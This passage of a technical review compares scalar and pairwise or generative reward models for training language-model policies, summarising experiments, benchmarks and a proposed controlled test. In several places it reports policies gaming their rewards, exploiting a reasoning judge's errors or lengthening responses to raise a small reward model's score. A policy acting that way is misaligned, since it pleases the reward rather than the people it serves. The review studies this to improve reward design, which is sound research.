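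Ranks can therefore improve training with a scalar model too. But with eight responses per prompt, the rank advantages in this experiment are about 30% larger than GRPO's, measured by their root mean square. This has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and could partly explain why the rank-trained policy did better and why it reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by passing their win counts through GRPO's usual normalization.

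The RRC results do not show a benefit from representing cycles either. The version with eight votes per pair breaks cycles with an approximate Kemeny rule, which settles the most one-sided pairs first and discards any later verdict that would create a cycle. Leaving this step out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 points with the 8B judge, though both differences are within sampling error.

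The anchor results support the same conclusion. Because the anchors do not change during training, a response's expected number of wins against them is a fixed scalar reward. This reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, yet it performed about as well as win counts within the group and produced the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, 41.3%. The judge's pairwise verdicts were useful for computing a better scalar reward.

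If the policy improves until nearly all its responses beat every fixed anchor, the rewards become equal and training stops. The developer then has to generate stronger anchors, which changes the reward.

### A judge that scores one response at a time

If the policy needs a scalar anyway, a developer can train a generative judge to write one. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with ordinary preference pairs, without human ratings of individual responses. The method, also listed as IRPO, trains the judge to read one response, write a critique and give a score from 0 to 10.

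During training, the judge writes four critiques and scores for the chosen response and four for the rejected one. Each score for the chosen response earns a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected response. For example, if the rejected response scores 4, 5, 6 and 7, its average is 5.5, so scores of 6, 7 and 8 for the chosen response earn 1, while a score of 5 earns −1. GRPO then makes the successful critiques and scores more likely. When annotators marked a preference as especially strong, the scores must differ by at least an extra point.

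Song and colleagues derived the method from the BT model by treating each written score as a random sample of the response's quality. Training collapsed when the BT probability itself was the reward, because the judge could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart. Comparing each score with the other group's average rewards only the correct order.

The table compares three reward models that Song and colleagues trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs.

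| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar BT model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Generative judge that compares pairs | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM, one response at a time | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM almost matched the pairwise judge on average, though it was 4.7 points worse on RM-Bench and 3.5 points better on JudgeBench. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B and an equal number of training samples, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Reading both responses together therefore seems to account for only a small part of the pairwise judge's advantage over the BT model. Written reasoning accounts for some of the rest, since training the 8B version of IRPM to score without a critique lowered its average from 74.0 to 71.6.

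Judges that write scores have trouble separating similar responses. Zhang and colleagues found that, as a policy improved, such a judge gave nearly the same score to all the policy's attempts, and that repeated scores for one attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. The 32B version of IRPM gave both responses exactly the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight scores per response reduced this to 0.5% and raised the model's accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. For 16 responses, this averaging takes 128 calls, about as many as judging every pair once.

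Song and colleagues also used IRPM to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from a range of academic subjects. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with RRM, a pairwise judge, or an older scalar model from Skywork. With four scores per response, IRPM reached 56.6% and also beat RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but it then needed 32 calls for each group of eight responses, as many as RRM. The competing reward models had different training data and sometimes different base models, so these results show that IRPM can train a policy well but not that its format is better.

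The time measurements are better matched. All three reward models in the table use Qwen3-32B, with the same data and hardware.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Total | Reward computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar BT model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |

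IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge but saves 61 hours in each reinforcement learning run, so its advantage grows if the developer reuses it for several runs. Compared with the BT model, it adds only nine hours per run but takes 61 hours longer to train. A developer who needs only one policy may find that extra training time harder to justify.

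## Comparing the policies that each kind of reward produces

A pairwise judge that costs more to train and run is worth the expense only if it produces a better policy, and benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether it will. In some experiments, the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. In the few experiments that used both scalar and generative rewards, the resulting policies differed little.

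### Reasoning judges in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of pairwise judge on short stories, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Both kinds are built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges read two stories and immediately name the better one, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.

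All these judges were trained on labels from one larger reference judge, Qwen3-32B. It had been trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one, and its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabeled about 21,800 other pairs to train the smaller judges. The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the thinking judges by GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts.

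The researchers then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair is dropped. Otherwise, DPO makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. DPO uses the verdict directly, so it doesn't need a numerical reward.

Every ten steps, the reference judge compared the policies' stories, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the results. Elo is a BT model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

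The thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
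| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sampled comparisons. They leave out variation between training runs because each setting had one run per judge.

In a separate fit of the ratings, where judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the thinking judge. That gap corresponds to the answer-only judge's policy winning 71% of comparisons between the two. The thinking judge's policy peaked at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so the policy was exploiting errors that the reference judge did not share.

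By step 460, even a thinking judge with no training on these preferences had produced a better-rated policy, at 542. Ten steps earlier, its policy was rated 414 and the other policy 577. Ratings of single snapshots are clearly noisy, and a peak is the highest of about 47 of them. The average drop from peak to final snapshot is harder to attribute to noise, at 130 points with thinking judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

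More training could also make a judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. A 4B thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy. The size of the judge mattered about as much as its format. With a 4B policy, replacing the 4B answer-only judge with the 14B one raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630.

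The experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. The reference judge may also have favored the answer-only judges, since it was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning and they may have shared its particular preferences.

Raychev and colleagues checked this by having a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the peak snapshots. Overall, it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons. With 4B judges, it preferred that policy in 17 of 40, although the ratings in the table imply a win rate of 69%. With 14B judges, it did so in 25 of 40, against an implied 82%. Forty comparisons leave a wide margin of error, but the win rate was well below the implied one in both settings, so the ranking of the two formats remains doubtful.

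The finding about accuracy holds up better, because the same reference judge labeled the data used to measure accuracy and rated the policies. Rewards that agreed with the judge more often on a fixed set of human stories did not lead to policies that the judge rated higher.

The experiment did not include a scalar reward model, so it provides no direct evidence about Bradley-Terry training. Adding one would have been simple, since online DPO only requires a way to determine which of two stories scores higher.

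### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The thinking judges were rewarded only for their verdicts. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these judges may have learned reasoning that became unreliable on the policy's new stories.

Other experiments make it more plausible. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge picks the right response but misses the reason it is better. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a comforting message to a clinical one, but does so because the comforting message has bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's explanation matched.

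Two generative judges with almost equal accuracy were each used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | The same, RewardBench 2 |
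|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 59.0% | 36.7% |

Two judges are too few to establish the cause, especially since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. But Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on verdicts alone can make the problem worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. The share hardly changed for Qwen3-8B. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only when both its verdict and explanation were right raised its accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share to 29.2%.

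*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a judge that lists the differences between two responses before choosing one. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's RewardBench score from 84.2 to 85.4, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason from 11.5% to 21.6%.

Wang and colleagues, who had found the problem by comparing judges' critiques with human ones, tested how it affects a policy. They trained two 7-billion-parameter judges, rewarding one only for correct verdicts and the other also for making the same main criticisms as people. They then used each judge to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for 100 steps on prompts from HelpSteer3. A double-elimination tournament converted the judge's verdicts into rewards.

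On the second version of Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the critique-trained judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judge models. Its responses were shorter, so length does not explain the result. The difference between the policies is large given that the critique-trained judge was only 1.9 points more accurate on average across seven benchmarks.

A scalar model may also rank responses correctly for the wrong reason, and it gives no explanation to check. A developer can still look for such errors by testing the model on pairs where the response with worse content has the more appealing style, as RM-Bench does.

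### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues used 17 scalar reward models in PPO, and the individual results show where a benchmark score misleads. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on the nine test tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
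| Built on a Tulu model, trained on the policy's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Poor models for comparison, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The two averages cover different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best for selecting responses, but using it for PPO raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Without the three poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO.

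Among the nine matched models, the PPO results span only 1.2 points, and the best result came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Benchmark scores were therefore enough to identify a very bad reward model but not to rank the decent ones. Since Malik and colleagues report the best snapshot of each PPO run, their figures would not show a late decline like the one in the story experiment.

The mismatch between the policy and the Llama-based reward models seems slight, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues don't establish why it matters so much, but they found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do, which might shift the policy towards a different style. Low reward variance on the policy's own responses is another possible cause.

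They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model, which means training on similar data but starting from the policy's own model. The experiment did not test whether generative judges also need to match the policy.

Other benchmarks have the same difficulty. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of leading reward models and the results of training with them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting ranking mistakes by how much they harm policy-gradient training, since some mistakes are harmless or even help. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

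A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict policy performance better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

### Scalar and generative rewards side by side

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, using a different reward model to choose the training pairs in each run. The table shows the results in percent.

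| Source of the preference pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, scalar | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, scalar | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| General AI judge | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RubricRM, generative | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RIGHTDIFF-8B, generative | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

The policy trained with the best generative judge scored higher than the one trained with the best scalar model, by 1.0 point after length control and by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. The standard errors of such differences are up to about 2.5 and 3 points, respectively, so these results do not show which is better. The gap between two scalar models, Skywork and ArmoRM, was larger, at 3.4 points. DPO with a general AI judge made the policy worse.

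Unlike the scalar models, RIGHTDIFF also learned from 55,000 preference pairs with detailed annotations from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base models differed too, so even a clear lead for RIGHTDIFF would not have shown that generative judges are better.

Chen and colleagues say that RIGHTDIFF avoids rewarding length, but their figures do not support this. Length control lowers the RIGHTDIFF policy's win rate by 4.6 points and the Skywork policy's by only 3.3. ArmoRM, whose policy did poorly, scores higher than RIGHTDIFF-8B on RewardBench (90.4 to 86.1) but lower on RM-Bench (67.7 to 76.1). In this case, RM-Bench, which penalizes a preference for style, predicted policy performance better than RewardBench did.

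A comparison from online shopping avoids the problem of length, because the model judges how relevant a product is to a search. *SHE* (2025) adds either a scalar or a generative reward model to the same reinforcement learning pipeline and tests the results on 13,000 samples. Macro F1, which averages an accuracy-like score over the categories, was 77.04 for the baseline, 77.31 with the scalar model and 77.66 with the generative one. Sampling error alone could produce the 0.35-point difference between the two reward models.

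The choice between generative judges may matter little too. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to combine breadth and depth in its analyses, then compared it with four other judges as a source of DPO data for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each of 50,000 prompts. For each prompt, each judge compared all ten pairs of answers, and the answers with the most and fewest wins became the chosen and rejected responses.

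The policy's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose from 5.3% to between 10.5% and 12.1%, depending on the judge. The judges' average accuracies varied much more, from 65.2% to 79.4%. The least accurate judge's policy scored 11.1%, while the lowest score, 10.5%, came from a judge with 74.7% accuracy. Taking the best and worst of five answers probably made the choice of judge less important, since those two answers are often far apart in quality. Zhang and colleagues included a scalar Skywork model in their accuracy tests but not in this comparison.

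The table brings the policy experiments together.

| Source | Rewards compared | Policy and algorithm | Result | Length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scalar Skywork model and generative RIGHTDIFF-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | AlpacaEval 2: 41.5% and 42.5% | Yes |
| *SHE* | Scalar and generative | Search relevance model, reinforcement learning | Macro F1: 77.31 and 77.66 | Not relevant |
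| Raychev and colleagues | Generative, answer-only and thinking | Qwen3-4B, online DPO | Peak Elo with 4B judges: 961 and 803 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Generative, trained with and without human critiques | 7B reasoning model, GRPO | Arena-Hard: 52% against 39% | No, but the winner wrote less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five generative judges | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Average of two benchmarks: 10.5% to 12.1% | Not stated |

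Only the first two rows include a scalar model, and neither shows a clear difference. In the RRC experiments, a generative judge had a larger advantage, but the scalar scores there did not go through the same conversion.

### What laboratories report

While building its own models, NVIDIA compared reward models of different sizes for training a 7-billion-parameter policy (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). The policy scored highest on Arena-Hard, after a correction for style, when trained with the largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, whereas response lengths were much more stable with the largest one.

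The larger reward model also raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by about 3% over the smaller one, but changed code results by less than 1%. NVIDIA found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score, and that how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more. The test compared reward model sizes rather than scalar and pairwise designs, but it suggests that a developer whose policy is exploiting a small reward model should try a larger one before changing the format.

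Reflection chose pairwise judging, with a length penalty, for Beam, the open-weight model it released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rewards from comparing each response with an anchor worked better than scores for single responses or rewards based on the judge's preference logits. This agrees with the RRC result that a judge's verdicts can be more useful than its probabilities. As in RRC, the policy still receives one number per response.

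### A fair test

These experiments usually change several things at once, so they don't settle the choice between scalar and pairwise rewards. A decisive experiment would start by training four reward models from the same base model on the same preference labels.

| | Immediate output | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one response | Scalar BT model | Generative judge that writes a score |
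| Reads two responses | Pairwise preference model | Generative judge that writes a verdict |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of reading two responses together, and comparing the columns would show the effect of reasoning. All the models should receive the same critiques and ratings. Their base model should be the one the policy started from, because a mismatch hurt PPO considerably in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

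Reasoning judges usually need to be trained with reinforcement learning, while the other two designs don't. A fifth judge, trained with reinforcement learning but made to answer without reasoning first, would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

Reward designs should be compared twice, once with reward models of equal size and once with equal total inference compute. The first comparison shows what each design adds. In the second, the scalar side could use a model several times larger or average the scores of several models, because a scalar model needs far fewer calls than a judge that compares every pair. Without the second comparison, a developer cannot tell whether the money for a pairwise judge would be better spent on a larger scalar model.

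The outputs of all the reward models should also be converted to rewards in the same way before GRPO. The simplest method is to rank the responses in each group and assign evenly spaced rewards by rank. A second GRPO run with the scalar model's raw scores would show how much the conversion contributes. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses part of this design. It trains one policy on a judge's separate scores and another on win rates from comparing every pair, which isolates the effect of replacing absolute scores with comparisons.

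Every policy should have the same length penalty during training, and the final comparison should correct for any remaining difference in length. Each setting needs several training runs. The experimenters should also use separate prompts to choose which snapshot to test, and report results from the end of training as well as the peak, so that a late decline is visible.

Researchers could test whether a pairwise judge's advantage comes from representing cycles by labeling all three pairs among three responses for some of the test prompts. If the judge helps only where the labels form stable cycles, it has an ability that no scalar model can copy. If it helps equally elsewhere, it is just a more accurate judge, and a scalar model trained on its verdicts might get much of the same gain.

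People should make the final comparison, without knowing which policy wrote which response and with the order randomized. A language-model judge could share preferences with one of the reward models, as the reference judge may have done in the story experiment. The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 780 independent comparisons, not counting ties. For a true win rate of 53%, it needs about 2,200.
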